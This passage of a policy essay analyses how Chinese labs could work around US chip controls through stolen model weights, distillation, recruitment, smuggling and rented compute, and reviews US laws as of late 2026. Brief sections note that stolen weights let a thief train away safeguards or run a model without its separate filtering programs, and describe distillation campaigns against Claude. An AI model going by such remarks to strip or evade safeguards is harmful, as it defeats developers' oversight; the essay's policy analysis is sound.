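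Ding's lawyer argued that his client had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Even a more capable thief would have needed Google's chips, or factories able to copy them, and a team able to run thousands of them together. A large company such as Huawei could have made better use of the same documents. The case is therefore weak evidence of what organised theft could achieve.

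### The cost of keeping researchers out

The United States could try to close this path by admitting fewer Chinese students and researchers, but it would lose many people who would otherwise have stayed. If it had turned away everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, it would have lost the 87 who remained in order to deny American experience to the ten who later went to China. Even at the more recent return rate of 28%, it would lose more than two researchers for each one it kept from taking American training back to China. Those it turned away might also join Chinese labs sooner.

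Counting the returnees understates their value to China, because one of them founded Moonshot, though visa officials could hardly have predicted that. Turning away Chinese researchers would also be a large loss to American AI, since about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, the same share as have one from the United States.

The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to a Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026). Chinese students have faced visa delays and suspicion of spying, and Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. It is hard to say how much of the fall American policy caused, because the pandemic also restricted travel and Chinese labs now offer much better jobs. A Hoover Institution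 summary of the first DeepSeek study warns that visa restrictions could speed up China's own training of researchers.

The United States has made the mistake of driving away a foreign scientist before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. American officials kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

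## What stolen model weights would replace

A country short of chips could skip training by stealing the weights of an American frontier model. The documents Linwei Ding took from Google would have helped a company build a data centre, but they did not include a model to run in it. Stealing weights would be substitution rather than leakage, because it would reduce the need for training chips without adding any chips. The country would still need chips to run the model and, like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers, would not learn how to make the next one.

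### What the weights contain

In a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) describes them as the product of everything that makes an advanced model hard to build, including compute, data and better algorithms. Recreating a model requires all of these, but someone who already has the weights needs only enough compute for inference and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the weights may reveal. RAND puts the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

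The weights also save the thief from having to repeat the experiments behind the final training run, which often take more compute than the run itself. But the weights do not show which ideas failed, how the developer prepared its data or which tasks it used for reinforcement learning, and a lab needs to know this to build a better model.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee also expects a thief to learn the architecture and little else about the method, unless the model was trained on its developer's internal documents, in which case it might reveal trade secrets when asked. A reader of the essay doubted that developers put such secrets in their training data. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets as well. Losing both would be much worse for the developer, but only part of the loss would come from the weights.

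### Chips to run the model and chips to train it

Suppose the stolen model has 3 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 3 terabytes, which requires 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The key-value cache would need additional memory.

Suppose also that the thief wants to run 10,000 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. A token takes about two operations per active parameter. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and reaches 10% of it, the agents need

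$$\frac{10{,}000\times 50\times 2\times 10^{11}}{0.1\times 10^{15}}=1{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

The 10% figure is realistic, since the speed DeepSeek reported for its own service on H800s works out to about 14%. Agents that read long documents would need more chips, because the calculation covers only the text they write.

Training takes far more. If the original developer used 10²⁷ operations, twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and its chips ran at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, it needed

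$$\frac{10^{27}}{0.4\times 10^{15}\times 8.64\times 10^{6}}\approx 290{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

This probably overstates the saving for a model of this size. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need to train on about 1,700 trillion tokens to use 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on. Reinforcement learning, or first training a larger teacher model, could explain part of the difference. If training took only 10²⁶ operations, it would need 29,000 chips, still 29 times as many as the agents would need.

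Serving the public takes much more compute than running 10,000 agents. The table assumes 50 million daily users and peak demand of twice the average.

| Task | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Hold one copy of the weights | 38 |
| Run 10,000 agents | 1,000 |
| Serve 50 million users, 20,000 tokens a day each | 46,000 |
| Serve 50 million users, 200,000 tokens a day each | 460,000 |
| Train with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 29,000 |
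| Train with 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | 290,000 |

People who work with coding agents can easily use 200,000 tokens a day. If most users did, serving the stolen model would take more chips than training it, and would need them for as long as the service ran rather than for 100 days. Stolen weights therefore save a large share of the total compute when the model serves a small group of users, but a much smaller share when it serves a mass market.

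Chip controls could hardly keep a determined state from getting 1,000 chips. That is less than 0.04% of Zakaria's estimate of China's compute, and fewer than the 1,600 or so H100s in the ALX Solutions smuggling case. Huawei's chips could also run the stolen model. Twenty-four Ascend 950s would have enough memory to hold the weights, although engineers would have to write software to run an unfamiliar model on them.

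### What people did with Llama's weights

Meta's Llama models let people use weights that they could not have afforded to train. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and up to 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download the model and run it at 8-bit precision on a single server with eight H100s.

Adapting such a model to a new purpose is cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers turned the smallest version of the first LLaMA into a chat assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Their paper is evidence of interest from the Chinese military, but not evidence that the tool worked well or that soldiers used it.

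With more chips, a company can also improve the model itself. The chief executive of Mistral, a French company, said in January 2024 that the company had retrained one of its models from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. That model came close to GPT-4 on some tests.

Nobody seems to have kept up with the frontier by continuing to train Llama's weights. DeepSeek's first large language model largely followed Llama's design, but DeepSeek trained its own weights. For a lab that planned to build a series of models, knowing how to train them was more useful than having a copy of someone else's model.

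Llama is an imperfect guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights. Thousands of people shared tools and fixes for Llama, while a thief would have to work in secret. But Llama models were usually weaker than the best closed models of the time, so stolen frontier weights would be a better starting point.

### A public service

Selling access to a stolen model seems the least attractive use of its weights. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money this way, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut the original developer. This argument is weaker for China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models. But a Chinese company would still need tens of thousands of chips and would have to compete with free Chinese models that are only a little worse. The original developer could also examine the public service and probably recognise its own model.

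### Military and cyber operations

A military or intelligence agency needs far fewer chips to run a stolen model than a company serving a mass market does. It could also train away the model's safeguards and use the model without the developer watching or cutting off access.

Some safeguards are programs separate from the model's weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. The main difference is that separate programs block more of Fable 5's dangerous answers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without those programs.

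Attackers can already misuse American models through ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. But Anthropic can detect this misuse because it runs the models. Stolen weights would let an attacker use a model without the developer detecting it or cutting off access. They would also give the attacker access to models that are not on general sale.

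Open-weight models offer the same secrecy for free, so the extra value of stolen weights depends on how much better they are. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that open-weight models typically performed between its Sonnet and Mythos models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks. The difference may be smaller in hacking. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic puts the hacking abilities of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 in the same class as those of Mythos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a Chinese rival, but to make this claim it had to concede that the rival had caught up with it in hacking.

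Even a short lead can be valuable in hacking, because an attacker only has to find a flaw before someone fixes it. But defenders would have the same model. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could secure critical software, and every flaw they fix is one fewer for a thief to use.

### Distillation at home

A thief could train a domestic model on the stolen model's outputs. If 1,000 chips together generated 500,000 tokens a second, they could produce 400 billion tokens in about nine days. That total matches Lambert's upper estimate for the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

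The data would also be better, because the thief would see the teacher's full reasoning. The thief could also have the teacher score the student's own answers token by token, a more efficient kind of distillation that isn't possible with a closed model.

Stolen weights would make American companies' defences against distillation irrelevant. Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning and paraphrases the text that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. In the company's tests, these changes clearly reduced how much other models improved at coding and hacking by training on its models' outputs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects more interest in stealing weights as such defences and stricter customer checks make other routes harder.

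Distillation could also make a public service practical. A student model with 30 billion active parameters would need about 14,000 chips, instead of 46,000, to serve the 50 million lighter users in the table. The lab could present the student as its own work, and outsiders would have trouble telling theft from ordinary distillation. Distillation is probably the main civilian value of stolen weights, although the lab would still need a good model of its own to train.

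### Faster AI research

The most valuable model to steal might be one its developer has not released, because a rival can't buy access to it or distil it from outside. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast, which could let a trailing country overtake the leader if it stole the model.

Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release it, but its staff use it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one test, models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 found 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 found 50.3%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model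 that could fully replace its research staff. On a broader index of capability, Model 2 was only about a month ahead. Anthropic believes AI has sped up its progress, but by less than a factor of two.

A thief with few chips would probably gain less from the model than Anthropic does. Suppose the stolen model doubled a lab's research labour. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.7 and the two have equal weights, research effort would rise by only 38%, and even five times the labour would not quite double it. Running the agents would also take chips away from experiments, and 1,000 chips is about half the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. The lab could run an open-weight model instead, so the gain from theft is only the difference between the two models.

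The stolen model might help more by choosing better experiments, as the best model did in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. A lab short of compute for experiments would value this more than extra programmers. With current capabilities, stealing an internal model would probably give a Chinese lab a useful but temporary boost. That could change quickly if future models can do most AI research.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

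Stolen weights lose most of their value once someone releases an equally good model for free. The leading models are now about four months ahead of open-weight models on average, but a particular model can stay ahead for longer. The leading models improve in jumps, and a thief would prefer a new model that was a large improvement over earlier ones.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 came close in January 2026, with 148.2, and Kimi K2.6 passed it in April, with 151.6. These scores are uncertain by several points, so a copy of GPT-5 stolen on its release date would have kept its lead over open-weight models for between five and a half and eight and a half months.

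Mythos suggests a similar period for hacking. Anthropic limited the release of its first version in April 2026 to head off a wave of cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). By mid-August, at least one security blogger considered the open-weight GLM-5.3 equally capable, and Anthropic had published its own comparison by the end of September. Someone who stole Mythos in April would have had an advantage in hacking for perhaps four to six months.

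A large stolen model can also become uneconomic to run as smaller models catch up. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used benchmark data for more than 5,000 models and found that the size needed for competitive scores had fallen more than tenfold in a year. At that rate, a 300-billion-parameter model could match the 3-trillion-parameter one after a year and fit on four chips instead of 38. The true rate is probably slower, because developers often tune small models to do well on popular benchmarks.

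The thief could slow this ageing by continuing to train the stolen model. Another 10²⁵ operations, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro in full, would take 2,900 chips 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Mistral's work with Llama 2 suggests that continuing to train an existing model can save a company a lot of time. But the thief would need its own data and methods, and would fall behind again if these were worse than the original developer's.

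Stolen weights would keep their value longer if tighter controls widened the gap between Chinese and American models, or if Chinese labs stopped releasing their best weights. A spy with lasting access could also keep stealing newer models. Banerjee notes that a developer would tighten security after discovering a theft, so the spy might get only one chance.

### Leaks and thefts so far

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. By 2024, RAND counted one case, or arguably two, of a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The first LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. A Mistral model followed in January 2024, and the company blamed a customer's employee. Meta released the better Llama 2 for free in July 2023, so the leaked LLaMA lost much of its value in under five months.

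The incidents reported in 2026 involved access to models or company systems rather than the loss of weights:

- April: Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not take any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
- October, OpenAI: Police arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported. The engineer pleaded not guilty.
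- October, Anthropic: The security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had not exposed weights or source code, according to eSecurity Planet.

The public record may be incomplete, since a spy agency that succeeded would keep quiet and its victim might not notice. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

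The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that the Chinese companies behind them did not have Claude's weights. Alibaba would have had little reason to query Claude millions of times if it could have run the model itself. This does not rule out theft by an intelligence agency that kept the weights to itself.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a developer can probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

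The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic's own August report states that the company's protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using new techniques, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

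Weights are easier to protect than some other secrets. They take up terabytes, so a developer can watch for large transfers, and most employees can use a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to weights. RAND notes that the architecture is much harder to protect, because more people need to know it and an engineer can remember it. So even if a developer protected its weights well, rivals could still learn its methods by hiring its staff.

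The measures needed for better security could also slow the development of new models, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, says the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. If a stolen model stays ahead of free ones for only four to eight months, a delay of even one or two months is a lot to accept for protecting it. The delay would be easier to justify for unreleased models that speed up AI research, which may be the most valuable to a thief and are easier to isolate because they have no outside customers.

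## Which paths a combined regime would have to close

Better protection for model weights would slow American developers down, and closing any other path would have drawbacks too. Whether closing a path is worth the drawbacks depends on what a lab short of chips gains from that path and what the lab would do without it. The table includes leakage because a regime that controls several inputs would also have to deal with it. The times are rough judgements from the cases.

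| Path | Compute it replaces | Time to pay off | Compute still needed | Follow or overtake | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency research | Training and inference | Months to years | Experiments, often several times the final run | Either, but rivals copy published methods | Limits on open research worldwide |
| Distillation | Experiments, some training | Weeks to months | A good base model and reinforcement learning | Mostly follow | Stricter customer checks, less useful outputs |
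| Domestic chips | Foreign chips in all three uses | Years | None, because it supplies compute | Could overtake, but probably not before 2030 | Lost sales for American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers |
| Recruitment | Some experiments; also helps chip factories | Years | Chips to test ideas | Either | More than two researchers lost for each one denied to China |
| Stolen weights | Training and the experiments behind it | Days to weeks after the theft | 1,000 chips for 10,000 agents, 46,000 or more for a mass service | Follow, unless the model speeds up AI research | Slower model development |
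| Smuggling and renting (leakage) | None, because it brings in chips | Weeks to months | None | Could overtake with enough chips | Lost sales, customer checks at data centres |

The fastest substitutes, distillation and stolen weights, both depend on a model that someone else has already built. The paths that could take a Chinese lab past the American frontier either bring in a lot of compute or take years. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead can therefore tolerate a lot of copying, but not if it wants to keep a dangerous capability out of China, because a lab that is seven months behind will still acquire that capability.

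### How the paths affect one another

A lab that loses one path may rely more on another. Suppose leakage supplies half of a lab's compute, roughly Zakaria's estimate for China as a whole, and distillation lets the lab reach the same result with a third of the compute. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the trend RAND reports. Losing the leaked chips would then set the lab back eight months, losing distillation about 13, and losing both about 21.

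In this simple model the two delays add up, so closing both paths at once has no special benefit. It does have one if the lab can adapt, because a lab that lost chips could respond by distilling more. If that raised the saving from threefold to fourfold, the lab would recover about three of the eight months, unless both paths were closed.

A shortage of chips makes stolen weights less valuable. Serving a stolen model to 50 million heavy users would take about 460,000 chips, roughly a sixth of Zakaria's estimate of China's compute. Recruits and efficiency research also achieve less when there are few chips for experiments. But no realistic shortage would prevent uses that need little compute, such as running 10,000 agents.

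Capabilities that one lab gains through distillation can also spread to others. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis of how capabilities that a few Chinese labs extracted from American models reach other Chinese labs through published designs and open-weight releases. Stopping most distillers may therefore achieve little if one skilled lab continues and publishes its weights.

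### The test of late 2026

In November 2026 two paths narrowed at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and on 19 November BIS began requiring licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies abroad. A week later Reuters reported delays at two Chinese labs, citing people familiar with them.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, its model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026) cites one person who said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.AI then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on renting could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

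Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

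Moonshot and Z.AI are already looking for alternatives. In *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Constantin (2026) describes how Moonshot began to distil from Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Moonshot is also trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

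Moonshot's change of teacher is the best evidence so far that distillation defences work, since a lab probably wouldn't switch if it could still get what it wanted from Claude. It also shows how easily a lab can avoid defences that only some companies adopt. Moving to Europe looks less promising as a workaround, because the BIS rule applies worldwide. It would help only if European operators obtained licences, stayed below the threshold or did not know who their customer was.

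The delays themselves are weaker evidence:

- All the information comes from anonymous sources, and only one of them blamed distillation safeguards for Z.AI's delay. Neither Z.AI nor Moonshot had responded to Reuters when it published.
- The rule on renting can't explain why Z.AI missed November. It had been in effect for a week, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February to get a licence.
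- GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4. That alone could easily delay a model by a month or two.
- Moonshot's 12 months is a forecast for a complete loss of overseas compute. The rule still permits small rentals, and BIS may grant licences for larger ones.

The forecast, if right, is evidence of how replaceable the rented chips are. If models stayed the same size and compute were the only bottleneck, a doubling of the interval would mean that Moonshot had lost about half of its usable compute. A lab that trains mainly on rented chips should lose more than half, so Moonshot presumably expects to replace some of them or to train smaller models.

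The effect on the gap with American labs could be large. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the frontier when it came out. Without updates, it would be about 11 months behind after six months and 17 after a year. Updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro narrow the gap, but Moonshot needs compute for those too.

Data-centre operators seem to take the rule seriously. The Business Times reported that Asian operators were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Rental prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers were leaving, but they also fall for other reasons.

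### The legal instruments

American law and policy cover the paths very unevenly. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Path | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Export licences for closed model weights (January 2025) | BIS never enforced them and removed the category in November 2026 |
| Distillation and misuse | Licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Unclear whether it still applies |
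| Distillation | White House memorandum NSTM-4 (April 2026) | Current policy, without penalties |
| Distillation | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | A House committee approved it in April; no sign that it has become law |
| Distillation | BLADE Act | Senators introduced it in August |
| Renting | BIS rule on remote access (November 2026) | In effect, with a grace period until 17 February 2027 |
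| Smuggling | Chip Security Act | A House committee approved it |
| Domestic chips | Existing controls on chipmaking tools; MATCH Act to close gaps in them | Controls in effect; Act pending |
| Recruitment | US-persons rule (October 2022) | In effect, with large gaps |
| Efficiency research | None | |

The 2025 rule on weights had little time to take effect. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. The rule would have stopped a company from sending weights to an unapproved data centre abroad, but its licence requirement would not have stopped someone from stealing them. Dropping the rule also caused confusion about chips. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had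 then bought Blackwells without the licences they still needed.

President Trump addressed theft more directly in a memorandum he signed in June 2026. He instructed national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

The strictest measure so far restricted access to models rather than weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities and a reported way of bypassing their safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone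 because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. By August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

The requirement would also have blocked foreign labs from distilling these models. But a company can hardly earn back the cost of a model it can't sell abroad, so the requirement suits only a few exceptionally dangerous models.

NSTM-4 is much milder. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* dates it to 23 April 2026. In it, the White House promises to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practices and "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillers can't replicate the full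 capabilities of American models.

As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would add penalties for foreign distillers and the resellers who give them access. The State Department would have 180 days to identify both groups, and it would publish a list of the distillers. The president could freeze the property of companies in either group, and a committee led by BIS would vote on adding companies to the Entity List.

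The bill's wording leaves gaps. The required vote covers only attacks after the first assessment, and the committee must vote within 210 days of the law taking effect. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover one month of distillation and none of the campaigns known today, though the president could still impose sanctions over those. The bill also defines an attack by how the distiller queries the model, so it might not cover a lab that buys records of other people's ordinary conversations.

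The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed attaching it to a larger bill (US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). Just Security had mentioned that it could be attached to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the measure had stalled in the Senate (Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026)).

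Two later bills have similar aims. The BLADE Act, a Senate bill, includes both export controls and financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). A bill from October would have federal standards officials write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

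### Closing several paths together

The main argument for a combined regime is that labs adapt to restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that any single point of control will fail. It suggests combining compute thresholds for training, limits on what users can ask of a model and how often, and identity checks for cloud users. A lab would find it much harder to get around all three than one or two.

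Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes a sequence of penalties for distillers. BIS would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued, the president could bar American cloud companies from providing them with training compute, and finally freeze their assets and punish foreign companies that helped them. At each step the government would say what the labs must do to have the penalties lifted. The paper argues that penalties are needed because American AI companies can only block accounts, which does distillers little harm. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Anthropic had linked 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February, but more than 23 million by September.

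The first step, putting a company on the Entity List, may not be enough. BIS listed Z.AI in January 2025, but the company has continued to release strong models, and American agencies named it in September 2026 as one of the companies distilling American models. Other Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. BIS wrote a rule that extends the restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned affiliates, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

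A regime can link penalties so that restrictions on one path help close another, and IAPS recommends tying distillation policy to chip access. A lab that hopes for a licence for rented Blackwells then has a reason to stop distilling. But this works only on labs that could otherwise get American chips legally, so the United States would have to grant some licences for the threat of losing access to deter anyone.

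### Guarding chips first

The case for concentrating on chips is that every other path needs them and governments can control them. A chip is a physical object that few factories can make, whereas anyone can copy a method or a file of weights. American Action Forum notes that China is strong in data, manufacturing and skilled people, which leaves compute as one of the few scarce inputs. The forum also cites figures showing that the United States, Europe and Japan create 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

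Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has called China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States. That fits the comparison above. Without much more compute, a Chinese lab could take the lead only through better methods that American labs could not copy, which is possible but hard to sustain.

Limited enforcement capacity is another reason to start with chips. BIS can't watch every data centre, and work on distillation lists takes staff away from smuggling cases. But companies run most of the defences against distillation and theft themselves, so improving those defences need not take much capacity from chip enforcement.

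Chip controls are the most important part of a regime meant to preserve an American lead. Alone, though, they would do little against small uses of a very capable model, such as a hacking operation with stolen weights. The developer's security therefore matters more if the aim is to keep one dangerous model out of other hands.

A regime meant to stop China from overtaking would first have to close off chip rental and smuggling while keeping the controls on memory and chipmaking tools. It would then have to close off distillation, the fastest way for a lab to make up for the chips it loses. The November rule and the new defences are a start, but neither has been in place long enough to show results.

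### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Supporters of selling chips argue that Chinese labs that build their software around Nvidia's products will find it hard to leave. Huawei would lose customers and revenue, and Washington could threaten to stop sales in a crisis. They argue that a ban gives up this influence and guarantees Huawei a market.

Since January 2026, the official policy on the H200 has been a cautious version of this. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, sellers must certify that the United States has enough chips, send the H200s to an independent American laboratory for testing, and check who will use them, including remote users.

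Beijing has so far refused to become dependent on American chips, as its limits on H200 imports show. Selling chips to create that dependence would also be badly timed. While Huawei can't meet demand, American chips would mostly add to China's compute. Once Huawei can meet demand, they would take more of its business, but Beijing would need them less.

Renting chips to China would preserve more influence than selling them, because an American or allied operator can cut off a rented chip the same day. The November rule requires licences for rentals rather than banning them, so BIS could use it to allow some. China would still gain the compute, and Moonshot's reported plans suggest that even the threat of losing rented chips pushes labs towards Chinese chips.

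### Leaving efficiency and talent open

Nobody has proposed a workable way to stop Chinese efficiency research. A ban on publishing would hurt American universities and small companies, and Chinese labs would still have their own ideas and everything already published.

Closing recruitment would also be a mistake, because American labs would lose more people than Chinese labs would be denied. Narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who take trade secrets, avoid most of this loss. Chip engineers are a better target for restrictions than AI researchers, but only the Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch governments can do much to restrict recruitment of the most valuable engineers.

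If these two paths stay open, controls can only delay others' progress. American Action Forum also draws this lesson from CoCom and recommends treating controls as a way to slow China rather than stop it. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate RAND reports, a capability that needs ten times a lab's compute today will be within its reach in a little over two years, even if the lab gets no more chips. A government that relies on controls to keep a dangerous capability from others therefore also needs a plan for when they have it.

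### Allies, open research and Chinese countermeasures

Restrictions also hurt allied countries, which have little say over them. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning or compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so strict controls on American models could push allies towards the Chinese labs that the controls are meant to hold back.

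That fallback is weaker but usable. In a joint British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts; the best closed models did so six or seven times. Nobody could take Kimi K3 away from a country that used it to look for weaknesses in its own defences, though that country would have a worse tool than its American allies.

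The United States also needs allies to make the controls work. Japanese and Dutch companies sell chipmaking tools that American companies are not allowed to sell, and how much compute Moonshot can rent may soon depend on European data centres. Chatham House argues that Washington's frequent policy changes make this cooperation harder, because suppliers can't plan around rules that may not last.

The main risk for researchers is how Congress defines distillation. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but objects that it relies on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that change often. Maldonado would limit the bill to systematic extraction through fraudulent accounts, require the government to publish a summary of its evidence, and protect academic research, security testing and open-source development.

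Her concern is realistic, because the bill's list of possible targets includes any foreigner who extracts a model's capabilities in breach of its terms. A British or Canadian student who trained a small model on Claude's answers could qualify as a target if the terms forbade it. The government would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the research. Full sanctions on Chinese labs would also create legal problems for American companies whose products use those labs' open-weight models.

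China can retaliate. In September it threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale. Critical minerals are likely to be the more serious target, according to Just Security, because American AI companies sell little in China. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, and a long cut-off would hurt its manufacturers. China's restrictions in 2010 led other countries to produce more, but that took time.

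Beijing could also stop its labs from releasing the weights of their best models. This would deprive American companies and allied governments of free models and make it harder for Chinese labs to learn from one another. China would also lose much of the foreign influence it has gained from its open models, so Beijing seems more likely to do this in response to full sanctions than to the measures now in force.
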